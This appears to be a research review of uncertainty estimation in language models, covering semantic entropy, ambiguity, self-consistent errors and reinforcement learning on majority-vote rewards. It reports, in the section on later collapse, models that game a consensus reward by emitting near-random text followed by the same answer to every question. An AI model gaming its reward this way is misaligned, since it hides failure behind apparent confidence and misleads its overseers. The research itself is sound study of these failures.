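Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example of a request for an animal that lives in the desert. If a model divides its probability equally among ten such animals, two sampled answers will disagree 90% of the time, although every answer is correct. A better measure of meaning would not remove the disagreement, because "camel" and "scorpion" mean different things.

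Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that no score based only on the model's answer probabilities can solve this problem. Let p be the model's distribution over answers with different meanings, and p* the true distribution. They define epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

EU = Σ_y p*(y) log(p*(y) / p(y))

which is 0 when the distributions match. If a question has a single correct answer t, EU is simply −log p(t), and disagreement is informative. Strong disagreement then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because if no answer has a probability above 0.4, the correct one does not either, and EU is at least 0.92.

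Low disagreement gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is overall. Suppose −log p(t), where t is the correct answer, averages 0.5 over all questions, and on 80% of them the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.9. That answer must be correct on at least 1 − 0.5/(2.30 × 0.8), or 73%, of those questions.

Neither guarantee holds when several answers can be correct. If a model gives four animals a probability of 1/4 each, EU is 0 when all four are equally good answers and log 4, or 1.39, when only one is correct. The sampled answers have the same distribution in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

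Ensembles have the same problem. Their usual score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If four networks each assign all their probability to a different animal, this score is as high as it can be, yet their average prediction may match the true distribution exactly. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble, so the same example applies to it.

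To test these results, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting how often each correct answer appears together with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, they counted heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and used TriviaQA for questions with one answer. The table shows their results averaged over six models. Each number is the chance that a score correctly ranks two questions by EU, so guessing would give 0.5.

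| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.818 | 0.547 | 0.613 |
| Sentence probability | 0.752 | 0.530 | 0.595 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.860 | 0.505 | 0.590 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.742 | 0.587 | 0.617 |

The scores did worse the more evenly the true distribution was spread over several answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many of them showed the reverse of the intended relationship, with high disagreement where epistemic uncertainty (EU) was low. A method based on repeated prompting averaged only 0.558 on MAQA, although it was designed for questions with several answers.

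These results concern EU, which measures whether the model reproduces the whole distribution of correct answers, and few users need that. A model that always answers "camel" is always right, yet its EU is very high because it gives the other animals almost no probability. The results therefore do not show that disagreement fails to detect wrong answers.

### A test that accepts any correct answer

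Goloburda and colleagues use a standard closer to what a user wants. They built 539 triplets of related questions from MAQA. The first question in each triplet has one correct answer. The second has several, any of which is accepted, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, for example by replacing the Jammu region with "that region" in a question about a language spoken there. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked and corrected them.

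GPT-5 also judged the answers. It accepted any correct answer to the first two kinds of question, but for the ambiguous kind it accepted only a request for clarification or a refusal. The next table gives the average PRR over five models for ten of the 16 methods. "Consistency" is the average dissimilarity between one output and the others.

| Method | One answer | Several answers | One answer and ambiguous | All three kinds |
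|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Number of meaning clusters | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Entailment, all pairs (U_Deg) | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Entailment graph (U_EigV) | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the output | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Average −log probability of samples | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
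| CoCoA, with probability | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods had a lower average PRR when the questions could have several answers or lacked information. This affects methods based on probability as well as those based on disagreement, because the total probability is divided among the correct answers. Semantic density, which measures how much of the samples' probability lies close in meaning to the delivered answer, was the best method for questions with one answer but only average for questions with several. Every PRR in the table is still well above 0, so disagreement was a useful warning of wrong answers in this test, whereas the results for EU were near chance.

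The averages hide large differences between models. The table below gives the PRR of the consistency score for each one.

| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, several answers | PRR, one answer | PRR, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 0.490 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.519 | 0.424 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.467 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.5% | 84.6% | 0.682 | 0.290 |
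| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.395 | 0.237 |

Most of the fall comes from the two strongest models. For the other three, the average PRR dropped only from 0.49 to 0.47. A stronger model may know more of the correct answers and so vary more among them. But scoring errors could also contribute. When any of several answers would do, the weaker models did better, as one would expect, but the two strongest did worse, possibly because they gave correct answers that were missing from the list of accepted ones. GPT-4.1 had only 44 answers marked wrong, so a few scoring mistakes could change its PRR considerably.

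Asking a model for all the correct answers at once may avoid the false alarm. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites an earlier study of MAQA in which entropy and consistency remained reliable. Tomov and colleagues note that this study asked for answers in that way. The complete list is then the single correct output, so differences between lists again suggest missing knowledge. This works only when the list is short enough to complete, and a list of desert animals would be too long.

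### Confidence spread over several outputs

Another approach looks for a gap between a group of good outputs and the rest. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, argue that a confident model may give high probability to many texts if many are valid, but should still give the poor ones very little. They take the 100 most probable texts from a beam search and compute two scores:

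ratio = p₁ / p_k

tail thinness = Σᵢ pᵢ²

The ratio compares the most probable text with the k-th. If k is no larger than the number of good texts, the ratio can be close to 1 even for a confident model, so Flores and colleagues tune k for each task. For tail thinness, they rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 and add up their squares. If three good texts are equally probable and the others have almost no probability, the result is 0.33, far above the 0.01 for 100 equally probable texts. But a single good text gives 1, so the measure still gives lower confidence when there are several good texts. The sum of squares is also the chance that two random draws from the list are identical, so tail thinness also measures agreement, using exact matching instead of BLEU.

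Flores and colleagues compared tail thinness with baselines that included BLEU variance over ten dropout outputs. They tested two fairly small models, BART and Flan-T5, on nine datasets. Tail thinness correlated more strongly with quality than BLEU variance did in 12 of the 18 comparisons. For BART's translations between Russian and English, the correlations were 0.78 for tail thinness and 0.41 for BLEU variance. BLEU variance did better on news summaries for both models, with 0.36 against 0.21 for Flan-T5 on XSum. The paper measured quality by word overlap, which may have favoured BLEU variance. It also reports only the absolute values of the correlations, so a score that ranked outputs in reverse order would look as good as one that ranked them correctly.

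### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can raise disagreement between good outputs. Staliūnaitė and colleagues quote a question from AmbigQA about what it is called "when you mix up the letters of a word". Both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers, but a model that alternates between them looks unreliable.

Goloburda and colleagues found the opposite failure. Their models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and three of the five never did. A model's sampled answers often agreed because they all relied on the same reading of the question. Gemma's uncertainty scores were lower for these questions than for ordinary questions it answered wrongly. A filter based on such scores would accept many of the answers, although the questions did not make clear what the user meant.

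Some methods try to measure ambiguity directly. They have a model write several clarifications c of a question x, answer each one, and compute

A(x) = H(Y | x) − E_c[H(Y | x, c)]

where H is the entropy of the answers Y. The difference is large when the answer depends on the clarification. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, show that it can mislead in both directions. Consider "When did the series The Office end?", which could refer to the British or the American series. A model that knows only the American date may give it for both, and A(x) is then 0. Conversely, two rewordings of the same clarification may lead to different answers, which makes a clear question look ambiguous.

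Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers, group clarifications that have the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. Averaged over three collections, this method detected ambiguous inputs with an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the answer-based method, and used between 1/26 and 1/4 of the output tokens. The reduction in tokens is more impressive than the AUROC, which is not far above chance (0.5).

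### Correcting the score for ambiguity

A system could give disagreement less weight on ambiguous questions if it could recognise them, but recognising them is difficult. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, describe earlier attempts to do this by prompting as largely equivalent to random guessing. Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead trained a classifier, which reached an AUROC of 0.69–0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

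They use its estimate â, the probability that a question is ambiguous, to combine two error predictors. One predictor, E_u, specialises in unambiguous questions and the other, E_a, in ambiguous ones:

predicted error = (1 − â) E_u + â E_a

The following results are PRRs for Qwen3 14B. In the column for true labels, the program uses each question's recorded label instead of the classifier's estimate.

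| Uncertainty score and collection | No ambiguity information | True labels | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| CoCoA, AmbigQA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| CoCoA, TriviaQA | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| Repeated prompting, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
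| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

The classifier's estimates often helped more than the true labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But for repeated prompting on TriviaQA, the true labels gave no gain, while the classifier nearly tripled the PRR. Much of that gain probably comes from other information the classifier has learned, such as how difficult a question is. The gains were small once the error predictor had all six uncertainty scores. The figures for AmbigQA and TriviaQA may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose their settings on the same questions they used to report results.

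One of their examples shows how delicate the correction is. Pac-Man has 256 or 21 levels, depending on what counts as a level. For a question about the number of levels, a predictor based on semantic entropy alone estimated a 73.8% chance of error, while a related version of the method that used the classifier estimated 0.0%. Yet the classifier gave this question an ambiguity score of 0.53, only slightly higher than the 0.44 it gave a question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

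### Open-ended writing

Nobody could list every correct story or reply in a conversation, so another standard is how much people's texts vary when they write for the same input. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) measured this variation in words, grammatical structure and meaning for four tasks. People varied little when they translated or simplified a sentence, and most when they replied in a dialogue.

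They then compared this variety with that of models from the period, which were much smaller than current ones. The translation model varied too little. Ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six different ways, while all ten of the model's outputs used the same phrase. In stories and dialogue, the models varied somewhat more than people. When a speaker in one dialogue had to take a business call, everyone who wrote a reply agreed in a few words. DialoGPT's replies, such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend", were long and varied.

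High disagreement was a useful warning in that dialogue only because people agreed on what to say. The same amount of disagreement could be normal after a more open remark. A fixed threshold cannot distinguish the two cases, and a system in use has no human replies to compare against. Human variation is also an uncertain standard, because some annotators wrote several replies to the same dialogue and may have made them different on purpose. Giulianelli and colleagues also found cases where a model matched human variety with replies that were incoherent or unkind, so the right amount of variation does not guarantee quality.

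In fiction, predictable text may be the greater problem. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 language models the beginnings of stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. Each model wrote the next sentence, and Sui compared the average negative log-probability the model assigned to the tokens in its own sentence and in the author's. This average, which is higher for less predictable text, was typically two to four times as high for the author's sentence. The gap was usually wider for models further trained to follow instructions.

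Sui's study measures token-level uncertainty within one continuation, so it does not show how much several stories from the same model would differ. Some of the gap is also expected, because a model samples its own sentence from the same probabilities used to score it. To allow for this, Sui also measured how much the preceding story raised each sentence's probability. The story authors' sentences were less predictable than the model's on this measure too.

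More surprising sentences also received slightly higher quality scores from a model trained on expert preferences. The average correlation was 0.07 for the authors' sentences and 0.11 for the models' own. Uncertainty usually goes with lower quality, so this is the reverse of the usual relation, but a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in rank. In roughly a third of the tests, quality peaked at high surprise and then declined. If disagreement between whole stories followed the same pattern, keeping only the most consistent stories would slightly favour duller writing.

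## When do outputs agree although they are wrong?

Sampled outputs can agree on a wrong answer when the model gives that answer a high probability, because agreement measures only how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The chance that two outputs give the same answer is the sum of the answers' squared probabilities, whichever answer is correct. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05. Two outputs would then agree with probability 0.905, and this would stay the same if the two probabilities were swapped and most outputs were wrong. Comparing the outputs by meaning instead of wording wouldn't reveal the error, since repeated answers of "Sydney" also have the same meaning.

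A model can consistently give the same false answer when its training text repeats it. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, stayed the same when they reordered the examples in the prompt. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, suggest why repeated text leads to such stable answers. In their simplified model, storing a context with k equally likely next tokens takes about k times as much capacity as storing one that always continues the same way. A myth that always appears in the same words should therefore be easy to learn precisely, although they did not test false statements.

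Outputs also agree when a model repeats a stock phrase. A chatbot that answers every remark with "I'm not sure what you mean" has a BLEU variance of 0, and so does a summariser that gives every crime report the headline "Police are investigating". Outputs may also agree because the model always interprets an ambiguous question the same way, as Goloburda and colleagues found.

### Self-consistent errors

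In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if an entailment classifier labelled all 16 answers as equivalent in meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise. Answers vary less at a low temperature, so a higher temperature would probably reveal uncertainty behind some of the self-consistent errors.

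Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and SciQ, a collection of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that resampling cannot reveal.

They then tested how well several methods separate correct answers from each kind of error. One method is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Another is to train a *probe*, a small classifier whose input is the model's internal activations. The table shows each method's AUROCs, averaged over four models and both collections.

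| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other collection | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Same probe plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe, trained on the same collection | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, because all 16 answers behind a self-consistent error form one cluster of meaning. A method that counts clusters therefore gives the error the lowest possible uncertainty, and a correct answer can at best tie with it. The AUROC of this method is half the share of correct answers that are also unanimous, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Semantic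 entropy can do slightly better because it also uses the answers' probabilities.

The results for the other methods are more informative, because the researchers did not use those methods' scores to select the errors. Every method, including the probes, did worse on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model's own activations may not contain enough information to identify these errors.

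The damage to a filter depends on how common self-consistent errors are. If they make up a share s of all errors, and the correct answers are the same in both tests, the overall AUROC of semantic entropy is

s × 0.46 + (1 − s) × 0.88

This gives 0.80 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if half are. So disagreement can become a worse warning of errors as models improve, even if it detects inconsistent errors as well as before.

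Combining disagreement with probability does not solve the problem. CoCoA multiplies the two signals, so its score is close to 0 whenever the samples agree with the delivered answer. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama 3.2 3B. CoCoA matched or slightly beat probability alone on three datasets, but on the school mathematics problems of GSM8k its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for probability. Repeated wrong calculations are one possible explanation. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest taking the larger of the two signals, so that either can trigger a warning. The system then withholds more answers but still misses errors that are both probable and unanimous.

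### The same error under different prompts

Tan and colleagues used models from 2024. More recent work has looked at consistency when the prompt changes, which can differ from consistency under resampling. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions, including medical questions from Med-HALT, and shuffled the answer options. They took the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice. This involves no randomness, so repeating an unchanged prompt would always have given the same choice. Yet several models changed their choice on more than half of the Med-HALT questions when the order of the options changed.

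Two chat models were right about equally often on Med-HALT but differed greatly in consistency.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions on which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% |

These figures set a minimum for the share of questions with persistent errors. Llama 3 gave the same answer under every order on 69.0% of the questions. Its average accuracy was 34.6%, so it was right every time on at most 34.6% of the questions and repeated the same wrong answer on at least 34.4%. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 4.7% for Llama 2. A user who judged the models by consistency would prefer Llama 3, although it was no more accurate.

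Ganesh and colleagues also checked whether four detection scores, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, track correctness or consistency. For each score, they compared a model's average on correct answers with its average on incorrect ones, did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers, and tested the differences across the 16 models. The differences were statistically significant in 11 of 12 tests for consistency and in six of 12 for correctness. Their conclusion that these methods detect "consistency, not correctness" is therefore too strong for the collections as a whole, but it fits TruthfulQA, where none of the four scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

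*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures whether a model applies a concept in the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, higher consistency was associated with greater vulnerability to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. This is only a correlation, and the measure differs from agreement between repeated outputs, but it suggests that persistent mistakes are also a problem beyond the trivia and science questions of the 2025 study.

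### How further training narrows the outputs

Developers usually train a language model further before they release it. In *instruction tuning*, the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Both methods can concentrate probability on fewer outputs.

There is little direct evidence that instruction tuning makes outputs agree on wrong answers. Ganesh and colleagues describe a question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, the base version of Llama 3 8B changed its answer, while the instruct version always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. One example does not establish a general effect. But if instruction tuning makes outputs less varied, that could explain why Fadeeva and colleagues found dissimilarity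 between random samples less informative for the instruct versions of all three models they tested.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) provide a clearer measurement for reinforcement learning in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems in two runs, one rewarding correct answers and the other rewarding agreement with the most common answer among 16 samples. After 20 steps, they tested both models on MATH-500, a set of 500 other problems. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

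| Reward | Accuracy of a single sample | Accuracy of the majority among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +26.2 | +9.9 |
| Agreement with the majority | +23.7 | +2.6 |

The agreement reward greatly improved single samples but hardly improved the majority answer. Most of the gain therefore came from samples moving toward answers that were already the most common. Even the reward for correct answers affected single samples much more than the majority answer.

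On the training problems, the researchers also compared the share of samples that matched the majority with the share that were correct. The gap grew from 9 to 15 points with the agreement reward but stayed at 9 to 10 points in the run that rewarded correct answers. Agreement and accuracy can thus rise together when the reward depends on correctness, but agreement rises more than accuracy when it is itself the reward.

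### Early gains from rewarding agreement

Rewarding agreement is attractive because it does not require knowing the correct answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each question 64 times, takes the most common answer as the label, and gives each output a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not. It trains the model on the test questions themselves, without showing it the correct answers. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

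| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, and accuracy also improved on tests not used for training. But Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models can benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness. The smaller gains of Llama 3.1 may be a better guide to what agreement contributes.

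Wilson and colleagues explain how a model can learn from labels that are often wrong. Training adds up the parameter changes computed from each question in a batch. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question. The changes from correct labels partly shared a direction, while those from wrong labels pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out.

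To test this explanation, they corrupted correct labels in two ways and compared the direction of the resulting update with the direction from clean labels. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the value at about 1. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which penalised long correct responses and rewarded short incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the value fell to −0.13, which means the update pointed away from the right direction. Errors that follow a common pattern are therefore much more harmful than unrelated ones.

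The cancellation also lets a model correct some of its wrong majority answers. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 majority answers were wrong before training, and 13 of these were right after 20 steps with the agreement reward. Resampling alone would change about a third as many.

### The later collapse

Longer training can reverse the gains from the majority reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with this reward on three collections of problems. On two of them, the model's best accuracy on new problems matched that of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A disagreement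 score that compares final answers would then indicate almost perfect confidence.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise and fall with five different rewards, four of them based on the model's confidence instead of majority agreement. Even with settings adjusted to make training more stable, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How it failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers too short, and two rewards for low entropy made the model repeat itself. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for code, where confidence rewards helped early in training but later risked reinforcing incorrect programs.

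He, Zuo and colleagues also derive how the majority reward concentrates probability. Let p be the current probability of the majority answer and β a setting that penalises changes to the model. If training fully optimised the reward for one round, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but the formula is the same whether or not the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise shows that a majority reward drives the most probable answer toward a probability of 1.

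He, Zuo and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The greedy answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already gave.

As with the consensus output, drawing more samples does not correct a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the errors of the vote into two parts. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let V be the chance that a finite sample has a different majority. The chance that the vote is wrong is

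B + (1 − 2B)V

More samples reduce V but leave B unchanged. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4, a majority vote of 15 samples is wrong 79% of the time, and a vote of 65 is wrong 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore give less weight to questions with divided votes. Their method matched or beat the strongest competitor in 24 of 30 tests, but they acknowledge that it cannot detect when a decisive majority is wrong.

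A common training method increases the pressure on minority answers. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a share f of the outputs match the majority, each of them receives √((1 − f)/f), and each of the others receives −√(f/(1 − f)). When 31 of 32 outputs agree, each of the 31 receives 0.18 and the other receives −5.57, even if it is the only correct one. *JURY-RL* (2026) identifies this imbalance as a cause of collapse.

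Rewarding the most common answer also causes problems when few outputs agree on it. If only four of 32 outputs give that answer, each of the four receives a normalized reward of 2.65, so a doubtful label has a large effect on training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a large and clear lead. This avoids many unreliable labels, but it still rewards errors that the model makes consistently.

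These calculations explain why a model becomes certain of its most probable answer to each question, but not why it would give the same answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes the latter to all questions sharing the same parameters. Making an answer more probable for one question also makes it slightly more probable for others, where it can then win more votes. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, and this may be easier to learn than how to solve mathematical problems.

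Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong labels cancel out does not rule out this outcome, because they followed training for only about 20 steps and the decline on DAPO began after hundreds. Even in that short run, the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would.

Short or narrow training can avoid collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping when accuracy peaks, which requires a small set of questions with known answers to detect. He, Zuo and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one test, they chose 32 problems for which the initial majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers, but its accuracy on other problems improved. They suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. A model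 can therefore improve on a benchmark while developing new self-consistent errors on its training questions.

### Checking with a second model

Self-consistent errors are easier to find if a second model does not repeat them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made such errors. This result comes from one pair of models, and the second was five times as large, so it may have known more of the answers. Two models of similar size or with similar training could share more errors.

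The simplest check is to ask both models and withhold the answer if they disagree. Suppose the first model is unanimous on 700 questions and right on 600 of them. If the second model repeats 10 of the first model's 100 errors and correctly answers 480 of the 600 questions the first model got right, the system delivers 490 answers, of which 2% are wrong, compared with 14% for the first model alone. However, the system also withholds 120 correct answers and has to run a second model on every question.

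Tan and colleagues instead have the second model read the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the second model's activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this estimate and one from a probe on the first model. Adding the second model improved detection of self-consistent errors whether or not training and testing used the same collection (see the earlier table).

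The second model's size mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, the first model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 if it was a Qwen model and 0.845 if it was a Llama model. With about 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. With the largest Qwen model, the best weight for the original probe was zero, so the gain came entirely from replacing that probe.

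This method needs no repeated sampling, but it needs labelled answers for training and access to both models' activations. It also runs a much larger model on every answer, and that model could arguably answer the questions instead. Processing a finished answer takes less compute than generating one, but the saving is small for answers of a few words.

### Changing the question and adding evidence

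Rephrasing a prompt can reveal errors that depend on its form, as reordering the options did on Med-HALT. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes SAC3, a method that compares answers to rephrased questions and also checks them with another model.

Each new wording takes at least one more run of the model. A program that writes paraphrases may also change the meaning of the question, in which case different answers can all be correct. Ganesh and colleagues used automatic paraphrases for some of their tests and did not check that the meaning stayed the same. Rephrasing can't reveal misconceptions that the model repeats under every wording, and these seem to make up most of its errors on TruthfulQA.

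In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, which gives the model information it may not have learned. Ganesh and colleagues tried this with Wikipedia on two collections of factual questions. More answers became consistently correct. Many persistent errors also became inconsistent, because different wordings of a question led the search program to different documents. The researchers present this as a new source of instability, but it could help a filter, since inconsistent errors are easier to detect. The test favoured retrieval, because both collections were built from Wikipedia.

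Retrieval requires maintaining a document collection, searching it and processing longer prompts, and it depends on finding a document that contains the answer. The evidence is stronger when a program can check an answer directly. *JURY-RL* uses the majority vote only to propose an answer and uses formal proof to decide whether to reward it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to correct popular but false answers during training. Such checks suit mathematics and code better than most summaries or translations.

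A second model is a weak check on the first when both have the same reason to be wrong. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where misconceptions are widespread, and two models that learned from similar text could both repeat such a misconception. Both models can also make the same error if they retrieve the same mistaken document. Models that exchange messages can pass errors to one another, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that consistency checks miss this transfer because they treat outputs as independent. A system that uses a second model as a check should therefore collect its answer before showing it the first model's answer.
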